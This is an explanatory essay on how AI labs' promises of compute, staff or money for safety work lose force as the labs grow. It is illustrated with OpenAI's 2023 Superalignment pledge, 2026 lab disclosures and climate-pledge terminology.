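# How to write AI safety resource commitments that keep their meaning as labs grow

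## What a safety resource commitment is and how growth weakens it

A safety resource commitment is an AI company's promise to devote a stated amount or share of its resources to AI safety work, which is roughly the research and testing meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The resource can be staff, money or compute (the processing capacity of the specialised chips that companies use to train and run their models). Safety teams compete for compute with the teams that build new models and those that serve customers, and a public promise is one way to protect their portion when chips run short.

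Growth makes such promises hard to write. Suppose a lab promises its safety researchers a fixed quantity of compute, equal to 20% of everything it has on the day of the promise. (OpenAI used the same percentage in its 2023 pledge.) The lab keeps expanding and the quantity stays put. If total compute grows by a factor $g$ each year, a quantity that starts out as a share $s$ of the total is worth, after $t$ years,

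$$\frac{s}{g^t}$$

With $s$ = 20%, the share runs down like this:

| Growth per year | Day of the promise | After 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| 3× | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 4× | 20% | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

When compute triples every year, safety's share halves about every seven and a half months. Its share over the whole period is higher than its share in the final year, but still small. If the lab has 1 unit of compute in the first year and then 3, 9 and 27, it has 40 units over four years. Safety gets 0.2 units a year, or 0.8 in all, which is only 2% of the total even though the lab kept its commitment.

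A safety team that keeps the same chips can do more with them as software improves. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series from a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, Jason Li estimated that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, so a given amount of compute could run nearly 1.8 times as much agent work. The team would therefore lose nothing if safety work were a fixed list of experiments. But a good part of the work has to grow with the models, because each new model needs new tests, and monitoring AI agents takes more compute when there are more agents to monitor. Better software also helps the rest of the lab, so it doesn't restore the safety team's share.

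### What labs spend compute on

A frontier lab, which builds the most capable models, uses compute for research and development and for inference, which means running finished models. Research and development covers the large training runs that produce new models and the many smaller experiments used to decide how to do those runs. Most inference serves customers, but labs also run models for their own staff, for instance as coding agents, and run safeguard classifiers, which are models that check customer traffic for misuse.

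Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed that labs publish this breakdown every two weeks, counted in GPU-hours (one AI chip used for one hour). Their example, which uses made-up numbers, gives 64% to research that improves capabilities, 4% to other research, 4% to safeguard classifiers and 19% to serving customers. Another 2% is customer traffic that feeds back into training, and 7% sits idle. A promise about "our compute" might refer to any of these pools.

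OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between research and development and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, out of $9.7 billion in total expenses. It also found that the final training runs for released models took only a small share of research compute spending at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. A lab that promised safety "20% of training compute", and meant only final runs, would therefore be promising 20% of a small part of its research compute.

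### How fast the total has grown

Tripling in a year is realistic. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so a lab that only kept up with the industry would have roughly tripled its compute too.

The leading labs seem to have done more than keep up. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the compute each lab uses, whether the lab rents the chips or gets them from a parent company. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, which express the capacity of different AI chips as a number of Nvidia H100s. From the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, Anthropic's compute grew from about 209,000 H100-equivalents to 1.19 million, a factor of 5.7, and Google DeepMind's grew from about 420,000 to 1.58 million, a factor of 3.8.

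Both factors are uncertain. For Anthropic, Epoch derived the 2024 figure from reported cloud bills and the 2025 figure from a memo in which OpenAI told investors how much data centre capacity Anthropic had. Anthropic's reported cloud spending rose only 2.7-fold between the two years, from $2.5 billion to $6.8 billion. These annual totals would miss a surge in the last months of 2025, and cheaper chips could also explain some of the gap between spending growth and the growth factor. Comparing opposite ends of the two years' 90% ranges gives a growth factor anywhere from just under 3 to nearly 12.

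The DeepMind estimate depends on how much of Google's compute the lab gets, and Epoch calls its 2024 value for that share "a fairly unprincipled guess". The guess affects the growth estimate less than it might, because the assumed share is almost the same in both years (44%, then 46%). Nearly all of the estimated growth comes from the growth of Google's whole fleet, from 1.36 million to 4.98 million H100-equivalents. If DeepMind's true share rose more than assumed during 2025, its compute grew faster than the estimate.

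The best evidence for 2026 is spending data. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You (2026) traced the company's spending on compute and infrastructure from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Higher prices account for some of the recent rise. About $5 billion of that quarter's spending went to short-term capacity, which cost markedly more than the same compute under multi-year contracts, according to a company document reported in the Chinese news item *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (TMTPost, 2026). The compute available to Anthropic has therefore probably grown more slowly in 2026 than its spending.

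There is also an argument that research compute in particular will keep growing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a model in which software progress is proportional to

$$(\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

where labour includes work done by AI. In this model the gain from one more unit of compute depends on the ratio of labour to compute. If AI tools make a lab's researchers four times as productive, that gain roughly doubles, and it stays above its old level until compute has quadrupled as well. Hence a lab whose researchers are speeding up has a strong reason to buy them more chips. This is a claim about incentives, and a shortage of chips or cash could get in the way. But if it is right, it applies to safety researchers too. They will have more ideas to test, and a fixed allotment will pinch sooner than the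 table suggests.

### Five routes of dilution

Dilution happens when a commitment loses practical force without being openly broken or withdrawn. The simplest cause is that a lab's total resources grow while the committed amount stays fixed. For example, a lab with 100,000 H100-equivalents might give its safety team 20,000 of them. If the lab's compute triples each year for two years while the team's allocation stays the same, the lab will have 900,000 and the team's share will have fallen from 20% to about 2%.

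The choice of yardstick can also weaken a commitment. Every commitment needs a baseline (the quantity it is measured from) or a denominator (the total that safety gets a share of). Suppose a lab promises 20% of its compute to safety and later says it meant research compute. If customers use half the chips, 10% of the total now satisfies the promise. The date of measurement matters too. If a lab's compute triples every year, 20% of what it had six months ago is 11.5% of what it has today.

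The meaning of "safety" can also widen. In Dean and Larsen's example, research that does not improve capabilities takes 4% of compute. They count all research that advances both safety and capabilities as capabilities research, and they admit that a crisp boundary is hard to draw. A lab with the same breakdown could decide that a quarter of its capabilities research also makes models safer, and count that work as safety. Its reported safety share would rise by 16 percentage points to 20%, even though its use of compute had not changed.

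Late delivery hurts a safety team more at a fast-growing lab than at a stable firm. Suppose a lab promises its safety team 20% of its current compute from January, but uses the chips for an urgent training run and delivers them the following January. If the lab's compute has tripled by then, the team gets every chip it was promised, but those chips are now a fifteenth of the lab's compute instead of a fifth. The lab also gives up less by delivering late, because the same chips become a smaller share of its compute each month.

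Finally, a lab can drop the promise without notice. It might give a figure for safety compute in its first annual report and omit it from the second, while the safety team goes back to asking for chips project by project. Outsiders could not tell this lab from one that still keeps its promise but has stopped reporting on it. Regular reporting makes such omissions easier to notice. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes compute allocation among three measurements the company has begun to share. If it shares them on a schedule, readers will see when one is missing.

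These routes multiply. Let $b$ be the portion of the lab's compute that the denominator covers, $q$ the portion of the counted work that was "safety" in the original sense, and $d$ the portion of the promised compute that the team really gets. The effective share is then

$$\frac{s \cdot b \cdot q \cdot d}{g^t}$$

If $b$, $q$ and $d$ are each one half, 20% becomes 2.5% before the lab has grown, and 0.8% after one year of tripling. Any one of these halvings might pass as a reasonable clarification or a temporary shortfall. A share commitment, which promises a percentage of the current total, removes $g$ from the formula but leaves the other three factors. Dropping the promise sets $d$ to zero.

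### Terms from climate pledges

Governments and companies that promise to cut greenhouse gas emissions have built up a vocabulary for these problems, and much of it transfers directly.

The base year is the year whose emissions serve as the baseline for promised cuts. An absolute target limits total emissions. A steelmaker that emitted 1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in its base year might promise to emit no more than 700,000 tonnes by 2030. An intensity target limits emissions per unit of output, such as per tonne of steel or per dollar of a country's GDP. If the steelmaker promises 30% less carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and then doubles its production, it can meet the target while emitting 40% more in total. A fixed-amount commitment on safety compute is like an absolute target, while a share commitment is like an intensity target because both are ratios whose denominator can change.

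Recalculation means restating the base-year figure so that later figures stay comparable. If the steelmaker buys a competitor, it adds the competitor's base-year emissions to its own. Without this adjustment, the purchase would look like a rise in pollution, and a later sale would look like a cut. A merger is a typical recalculation trigger, an event that obliges the promiser to restate the figure. Organic growth, the expansion of a firm's own operations, is not a trigger, so a steelmaker that builds a new mill keeps its old base-year figure.

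Assurance is an independent auditor's opinion on the reported numbers, and it has two levels. For limited assurance, the auditor makes modest checks and reports whether they found any sign that the numbers were wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers much more evidence and states that the numbers are right in all important respects.

Climate commitments are a useful comparison because governments and firms have made measurable promises for three decades while their economies and businesses changed size, and the record shows which designs held. The comparison is imperfect because growth makes a fixed limit on emissions harder to keep, whereas it makes a fixed allotment for safety easier to keep.

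## OpenAI's 20% compute pledge and the promises labs have made since

The best-known safety resource commitment is a fixed amount of compute that many readers took for a share. On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which had four years to find ways to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intentions, a problem the company called superintelligence alignment. OpenAI made the promise twice in the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). In the opening paragraph, it said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it said it was dedicating the same 20% "over the next four years" to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment".

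Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, wrote the post and led the team, which had about 20 people at the time. They wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person and then run it on a huge scale, so they would need compute more than staff. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a podcast interview published three weeks after the announcement, Filan (2023) asked why the figure was 20% and not 5% or 80%. Leike answered that it had to be large enough to show that OpenAI was serious, but that the company also needed a lot of compute to keep training frontier models.

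### What the wording left open

OpenAI's pledge covered only compute "secured to date" as of July 2023, so it did not apply to chips the company bought later. Leike told Filan that the phrase included everything OpenAI had access to or had on order. When Filan asked whether OpenAI would keep to roughly the same proportion as new chips came in, Leike said that it depended, because the team might need much less, or might need more and have to ask for it.

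So one of the two people who wrote the pledge did not treat it as a share commitment, though other people often did. The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which could be read as including four years of growth. In July 2024, five U.S. senators wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to ask about a commitment of 20% "of its computing resources", with no date.

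OpenAI did not specify a unit for "compute." It could have counted chips, electrical power, chip-hours or dollars, and these measures can give different shares when a company owns several generations of hardware. For example, the oldest fifth of a company's chips would provide much less than a fifth of its computing power.

OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023 "over the next four years" but gave no schedule. Kahn (2024), in the Fortune investigation *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quoted a source who said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1 or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. If one unit is all the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, running for one year, then 20% in every year totals 0.8 units, while 5% a year totals 0.2. The back-loaded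 schedule also totals 0.2, but the team would get most of it in the last year before the project's deadline.

OpenAI also did not make clear who would get the chips. The sentence mentioned a new team just before "this effort", which suggests that the chips were for that team. But in the later passage, OpenAI called the team its main research bet on the problem and said it expected many other teams to contribute.

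OpenAI named no auditor, set no date for a progress report and did not publish the total amount of compute from which it was promising a fifth. Leike argued in the same interview that audits of AI systems have to be independent of the lab, but the announcement included no plan for an independent audit of the compute.

### What the team received

Kahn spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, and all said it never got close to 20%. The team drew on the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, rather than on compute set aside to meet the pledge. Between budgets, researchers could request extra capacity, known internally as "flex" compute, but executives routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. The team did publish research, including experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but according to one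 source the lack of compute blocked its more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire Altman and lost his influence once Altman returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. The five accounts suggest that delivery depended on one executive's standing in the company, while the sixth suggests that the pledge was never budgeted. Either way, the public promise did not protect the team when it competed for chips each quarter.

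Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team ten months after the announcement and reassigned its remaining members.

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker that the team had between 1 and 2% of OpenAI's compute, according to four people who worked on or closely with it. One researcher told them that most of this was on the oldest cluster with the worst chips. The blogger thezvi quoted these passages at length in *OpenAI #16*, along with an exchange between Leike and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. When Leike complained, Murati told him to stop pressing the point, saying the commitment had never been realistic. Researchers believed that OpenAI kept its better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes.

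Most of this evidence is anonymous. Kahn's sources feared for their jobs or their equity, and OpenAI did not respond to his requests for comment. Still, two news organisations reached the same conclusion two years apart, and Leike's complaint is on the record. The team almost certainly got far less than the pledged 20%. The 1 to 2% range is less certain because it rests on what four people recalled or estimated.

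### Whether OpenAI broke its promise

The senators asked OpenAI whether it planned to honour the 20% and, "if not", what percentage it was really giving to safety research. This was a drafting mistake of their own, because OpenAI could answer yes without stating the percentage. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), chief strategy officer Jason Kwon replied that the company would continue to uphold its promise, which he described as 20% for safety-related research "over multiple years". Altman posted a similar message, reproduced in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*, saying that OpenAI had committed "at least 20%" of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company".

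OpenAI has a fair case on two points. The 2023 announcement said that many teams would contribute, and Leike himself told Filan that the compute was for "this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence". The four-year pledge also runs until July 2027. If OpenAI had delivered very little by May 2024, it was behind any even schedule but had not missed a deadline.

The team still had good reasons to expect the chips. Leike told Filan the commitment was an assurance that the compute would be there if the team's approach worked and it needed to run more. Murati's reported remark also fits badly with the company's later account. If safety work anywhere in OpenAI could count, 20% of the 2023 stock over several years should have been achievable, so it is odd to call that unrealistic. The remark makes more sense if both of them took the pledge to be a large allotment for Leike's team.

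More seriously, OpenAI's reply changed the purpose of the compute. The 2023 promise was for superintelligence alignment. In the same announcement, OpenAI said the new team's work was in addition to its existing work on the safety of current models, and on misuse, bias and disinformation. Leike told Filan that probably more than a hundred people outside the team were working on aligning the company's products. If "safety efforts across the entire company" includes their work, OpenAI could count work it would have done anyway towards the 20%.

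So the pledge's wording supports OpenAI on who could receive the compute but counts against it on what the compute was for. Until July 2027, nobody can show that OpenAI has broken the literal promise. Outsiders also can't show that OpenAI is keeping it without knowing how much compute the company had secured in July 2023 and how much has since gone to superintelligence alignment.

### What full delivery would have been worth

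OpenAI has since published its total capacity, measured by electrical power. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, gave 0.2 gigawatts for 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and about 1.9 for 2025; Sarah Friar is the company's chief financial officer. Epoch AI treats these as year-end figures. If the 2023 figure stands in for the compute "secured to date", the pledge works out like this:

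| Reading of the pledge | Capacity for alignment | Share of total, end of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in each of four years | 0.04 GW | 20% | 6.7% | 2.1% |
| 5% in each of four years | 0.01 GW | 5% | 1.7% | 0.5% |

So even on the generous reading, superintelligence alignment would have had only about 2% of OpenAI's compute by the end of 2025 if the company had fully kept its pledge. That is also the top of the range that the New Yorker's sources gave for the share the team actually got when the company was much smaller. An outsider who learned in late 2025 that alignment had 2% of the total could not have told from that number whether OpenAI had kept its promise or ignored it.

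Year-end capacity only approximates "secured to date" and could be too high or too low. OpenAI probably had less than 0.2 gigawatts running in July 2023, which would shrink the base, but counting chips on order would enlarge it. In the extreme case that OpenAI had already ordered by July 2023 everything it was running at the end of 2024, the base would be 0.6 gigawatts. A fifth of that is 0.12 gigawatts, or about 6% of capacity at the end of 2025, which is three times the table's figure but still less than a third of 20%.

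Power capacity also understates the growth, because newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year while its power capacity tripled. If the alignment effort had stayed on its 2023 hardware, its share would have fallen from 20% to 1.25% after two years, so the complaint about the oldest cluster matters. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If power capacity rises in step with spending, 0.04 gigawatts will be about 0.7% of the total at the end of this year, with six months of the pledge still to run.

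The same figures allow a rough estimate of how far the team's compute fell short of the pledge. With steady growth through 2024, OpenAI would have had about 0.3 gigawatts when it disbanded the team in May. One to two percent of that is 0.003 to 0.006 gigawatts, or 1.5 to 3% of the 2023 stock. This is well below 20%, and also below 5%, but it would satisfy the back-loaded schedule, under which OpenAI had to provide only 1 or 2% a year at first. If it provided 2% a year for three years, it would have to provide the remaining 14% in the fourth, or 0.028 gigawatts, which is about 1.5% of what it had at the end of 2025.

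### What labs promise in 2026

OpenAI's recent statements about safety resources are much vaguer than the 2023 pledge. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), an August post about a slowdown in its training, says the company is "continuing to invest aggressively in alignment research". In another statement, OpenAI promised to "continue pursuing technical solutions to alignment and monitoring". These promises specify no amount, so growth cannot dilute them.

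The August post does make one concrete commitment about access to compute. OpenAI was moving research into more secure computing environments, with many jobs on hold until they had moved, and it put safety and alignment work first in the queue. For a researcher waiting on chips, priority can matter as much as a promised percentage of compute, though this priority lasts only until the move is finished. The post also contains a 20% figure that readers could easily confuse with the old pledge. That figure is an estimate of the compute used for monitoring, as a proportion of the inference compute that OpenAI monitors.

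Anthropic has published a measurement showing that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Publishing this figure does not oblige the company to maintain it, and Anthropic does not appear to have promised safety a set share of its compute.

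Some of Anthropic's commitments are to carry out projects. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a framework for managing severe risks, provides for a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for safety work. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met two of these goals. One was to launch a set of ambitious research projects, and the company replaced it with more detailed goals for those projects. Goals like this are easy to mark as met, but a lab can launch a project with a handful of people or a hundred.

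Anthropic has also made a promise that grows with the company, although it doesn't cover safety research, which stays inside the company. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a new fund for purposes such as large donations to nonprofits. At the board's discretion, it will add another 2% for every 50% increase in its value above a set baseline. A lab can therefore write growth into a promise, but doing so creates new ambiguities. Suppose Anthropic's value rises to three times the baseline. If each step is 50% of the baseline, the company has passed four steps and the stake can reach 13%. If each step is 50% on top of the last, it has passed only two and the stake can reach 9%.

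Anthropic's newest commitments are measured in time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who heads the company, described a group of voluntary actions as first steps that Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time". Two of them are a six-week delay to a pretraining run and, as an experiment, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated for the forecasting group AI Futures Project that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He estimated that the wait would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks, provided Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. Neither action gives safety researchers any chips, but a fixed wait has one advantage over a fixed allotment of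 chips because the lab gives up more progress as its research speeds up.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, now SpaceX's AI division, have each published a safety framework similar in kind to Anthropic's. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, counts 11 companies that have followed Anthropic in adopting one. These frameworks set out how a company will assess severe risks and what it will do about them. A company can adopt one without promising any particular amount of compute, staff or money, so having a framework does not show whether any of these three labs has made a resource pledge.

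## Choosing what to promise: compute, staff or money

OpenAI promised compute, but a lab can also promise staff or money. Each can partly replace the others, because money buys chips and pays researchers, and chips now run AI agents that do some of a researcher's work. The choice still matters because compute, staffing and spending can each stay high, for different reasons, while safety researchers get less done.

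### Compute

The basic unit of compute is the GPU-hour. In *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Wheatley (2026) quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Dean and Larsen propose that labs log every job with its GPU-hours, chip type, period and, for research jobs, the person responsible.

The type of chip matters because a GPU-hour on an old chip provides much less computing. By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit format common in AI training, while its predecessor, the A100, does 312 trillion. Suppose a lab owns 10,000 of each and gives its safety team 4,000 A100s. The team then has 20% of the chips but less than 10% of the computing power. OpenAI's alignment researchers had a similar complaint about their old cluster.

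H100-equivalents correct for differences between chips by multiplying the number of each type by a ratio, such as 0.32 for an A100. But the right ratio depends on the task. Running a finished model often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic speed, and an A100 reads memory about 0.6 times as fast as an H100. So 10,000 A100s could count as 3,200 H100-equivalents or as 6,000, and a lab could make an old allotment look bigger by picking the higher ratio. Dean and Larsen recommend that labs publish their ratios. A promise can also fix one set of ratios for both the safety team's chips and the lab's total.

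When a lab publishes only its electrical capacity, outsiders have to estimate its compute from that figure. Epoch AI converted OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which is roughly 1.1 kilowatts each. This average is good enough for a whole company, but it would overstate the compute of a team using old chips.

H100-equivalents adjust for hardware but not for software. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in model capabilities, though compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A safety team that can't use the lab's newest models and training methods therefore gets less from each GPU-hour than teams that can, so a compute promise should include access to those models and methods.

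A lab also has to decide whether to promise the compute it allocates to a team or the compute the team uses. In Dean and Larsen's example, 7% of compute is idle, made up of spare chips, chips that are down and new racks not yet in use. If the lab assigned all of this to its safety team on paper, the share of compute allocated to research that doesn't improve capabilities would rise from 4% to 11% without any extra experiments. Counting only used compute prevents this, but it gives a team that is behind its quota a reason to run pointless jobs. It is better to promise working chips that the team can use when it wants, and to report separately how much it used.

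A compute commitment should state how many chips the safety team can reserve at a time and who, if anyone, can interrupt its jobs. A thousand GPU-hours can mean 1,000 chips for an hour or one chip for six weeks, and experiments on large models need many chips at once. If other teams can interrupt safety jobs, the safety team might get all its GPU-hours at night and at weekends and never finish a three-week training run.

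### Money

A budget covers chips, salaries and outside contracts in one figure, and accountants already track it. But a dollar buys different amounts of research at different times.

Suppose a lab gives its safety team $100 million a year for compute. At $2 per H100-hour, that buys 50 million hours. Then better chips halve the price of computing, and the lab quadruples its total compute budget but keeps the safety team's at $100 million. The lab can truthfully announce that the safety team's compute has doubled, although the team's share of the budget has fallen by three quarters.

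Prices can also rise, as they did for the short-term capacity that Anthropic bought in 2026. If the lab in the example charges its safety team a short-term price of $4 an hour, $100 million buys only 25 million hours, even if most of the lab's chips cost half as much under long contracts. When chips are scarce, a team with a budget but no reserved chips may be unable to spend it.

Pay is hard to value because labs give their staff shares. If a lab counts those shares at the current price, a rise in the price increases its reported safety spending without adding any work. A rising share price can also greatly reduce reported profit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing for its stock market listing, notes that Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. The filing also shows a loss of about $80 billion, because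 the rising share price forced the company to revalue some notes it had issued. A lab that had promised safety a share of profits could therefore owe nothing while its business was bringing in cash.

A lab can also inflate the figure by including shared overhead. If 5% of employees work on safety and the lab spends $2 billion on offices, executives and lawyers, it could add $100 million of that to its safety spending. A money promise is clearer if it covers only direct costs, values shares at their price on the day the lab grants them, and states the price the lab charges its own teams for compute.

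### Staff

Staff numbers are easy to understand but hard to define. In 2023 OpenAI could have reported about 20 safety staff or more than 100, depending on whether it counted only the Superalignment team or also the people aligning its products. Part-time work adds to the problem, since 100 engineers who each spend a tenth of their time on safety could be counted as 100 people or as 10 full-time equivalents. A lab can also keep the count steady while new hires replace its most experienced researchers.

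AI agents create a newer problem for staff commitments, because the amount of work one person can direct now varies enormously. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were running at once on one platform, and that its model Claude led 26% of research and development work. Wheatley explains that leading means making the more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take.

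A lab with 1,000 researchers could keep a promise to have 100 of them work on safety and still give safety very few of its agents. If the other 900 each run 30 agents and the safety researchers have only enough compute for three each, safety has 10% of the people but about 1% of the agents.

Agents can already do some safety research. According to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task*, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on how a weaker model can train a stronger one. Human researchers recovered 23% of the performance gap between the two models in seven days. The agents recovered 97% in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. A headcount would include none of the agents' work. The task suited agents because it had a numerical score to improve, which much safety research lacks.

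It is also unclear how much more a person gets done with AI help. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from its Mythos Preview model but did not make clear what the figure meant. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that AI help was worth as much as having staff work about 1.55 times as fast.

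But people are still needed to check the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human code review as the new constraint at Anthropic, because Claude writes code faster than people can check it. A promise of staff may therefore be more useful as a guarantee of human oversight than as a measure of how much research gets done.

### What the published figures cover

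None of the leading labs appears to publish a regular count of its safety staff or a safety budget. The best recent figure is from Anthropic, which did its own classification and found that safety work used 6% of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026. EconoTimes reported that AI-driven research and development used about 12% that week, though some projects may belong to both groups.

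Safety's share of research compute can be roughly converted into money. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion. If 60% of that went to research, as Epoch AI estimated for 2025, and safety received 6% of the research compute throughout the quarter, safety compute cost around $360 million in three months. Applying the same 6% to the estimated $4.1 billion of research compute in 2025 gives about $250 million for that whole year. On these assumptions, Anthropic's annual rate of spending on safety compute rose nearly sixfold while safety's share of research compute stayed at 6%. Neither figure includes salaries.

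### Why one input is not enough

The model Tadepalli used also comes from Greenblatt's article. In it, the rate of progress is proportional to $L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$, where $L$ is research labour and $C$ is research compute. Doubling both inputs doubles the rate. Doubling labour with compute fixed multiplies it by $2^{0.55}$, or about 1.46, but the whole gain disappears if the lab then cuts the team's compute to 43% of its old level. Similarly, a team with twice the compute progresses no faster than before if its labour falls to 57% of its old level.

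Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, in either order. The table gives the rate of progress as a multiple of its starting level under all three versions:

| Change to the safety team | Labour 0.3, compute 0.7 | Labour 0.55, compute 0.45 | Labour 0.7, compute 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour doubles, compute fixed | 1.23 | 1.46 | 1.62 |
| Compute doubles, labour fixed | 1.62 | 1.37 | 1.23 |
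| Labour doubles, compute falls to a tenth | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.81 |

In every version, a lab could double its safety team's labour and still slow the team down by starving it of compute.

Some of the model's assumptions make a staff promise look better than it is. It treats doubling labour as everyone working twice as fast, but Redwood Research notes that hiring twice as many people is worth much less. The model also ignores diminishing returns as the easier ideas run out, and Greenblatt trusts it only for changes of less than about thirtyfold. He built it for research that improves AI software, so applying it to safety research is a further guess. Theoretical work probably needs less compute than the model implies, and experiments on large AI models probably need more.

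A more basic objection is that labour and compute may be poorer substitutes than the formula supposes. In Greenblatt's formula, enough extra labour can always make up for missing compute. An alternative, with both inputs measured relative to their starting levels, is

$$\left(\frac{0.55}{L} + \frac{0.45}{C}\right)^{-1}$$

In this version, doubling labour multiplies the rate of progress by 1.38, and even unlimited labour can't multiply it by more than 2.2 while compute stays fixed. Doubling labour and cutting compute to a tenth reduces progress to 21% of its original rate, compared with 52% in Greenblatt's version.

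Greenblatt thinks his own formula is closer to the truth, but spending data are inconclusive. Computing has become cheaper relative to wages, yet labs haven't shifted their budgets towards staff, which suggests that compute can replace staff fairly well. But frontier-scale experiments have become more expensive, and labs have still put more of their money into compute, which suggests that they can't do without compute. The case for promising both compute and staff is stronger if they are poor substitutes, because a shortage of one then does more harm.

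Evidence from inside a lab hasn't resolved this either. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI itself, but Tadepalli attributes less than half to AI after accounting for growth in research compute. Outsiders can't easily check who is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A drafter should therefore avoid units such as "the equivalent of 200 researchers", which would let the lab decide how much compute counts as one researcher.

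### Matching the unit to the aim

The best commitment for protecting a safety research team combines compute, measured in H100-equivalent hours at a stated priority, with a minimum number of full-time researchers. If the lab can manage only one, compute should come first because it is easier to verify and can run agents that do some of the missing researchers' work. The team would still need enough people to choose the questions and check the answers.

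Compute alone is usually enough to compare labs or follow one lab over time. Staff counts depend too much on job titles, and budgets depend too much on share prices and internal charges.

For human oversight of AI agents, a lab should promise staff in proportion to the amount of agent work that people have to review. If a lab had 30,000 agents and 100 reviewers, each reviewer would be responsible for 300 agents. A promise of 100 reviewers would soon mean little if the number of agents kept doubling. The lab should also promise the reviewers compute to run AI monitors, which they will need to decide which work to look at.

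Money suits research outside the lab, because universities and nonprofits can spend it on whatever they lack. Cash paid on fixed dates is more dependable than shares, whose value may fall before the recipient can sell them. Outside researchers who study frontier models also need access to them, which a grant can't buy unless the lab agrees to provide it.

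## Choosing between a fixed amount, a share and a rising floor

Once a lab has chosen what to promise, it must decide how the promised quantity will change as the lab grows. It can promise a fixed amount, a percentage of its current total, or a minimum that rises by some other rule. Climate negotiators have argued over the same options since the late 1990s. Their arguments also apply to AI labs, but sometimes lead to the opposite conclusion.

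### Ceilings and floors

A fixed safety resource commitment sets a minimum, so it gets easier to meet as a lab grows, whereas a fixed emissions pledge sets a maximum and gets harder to meet with growth.

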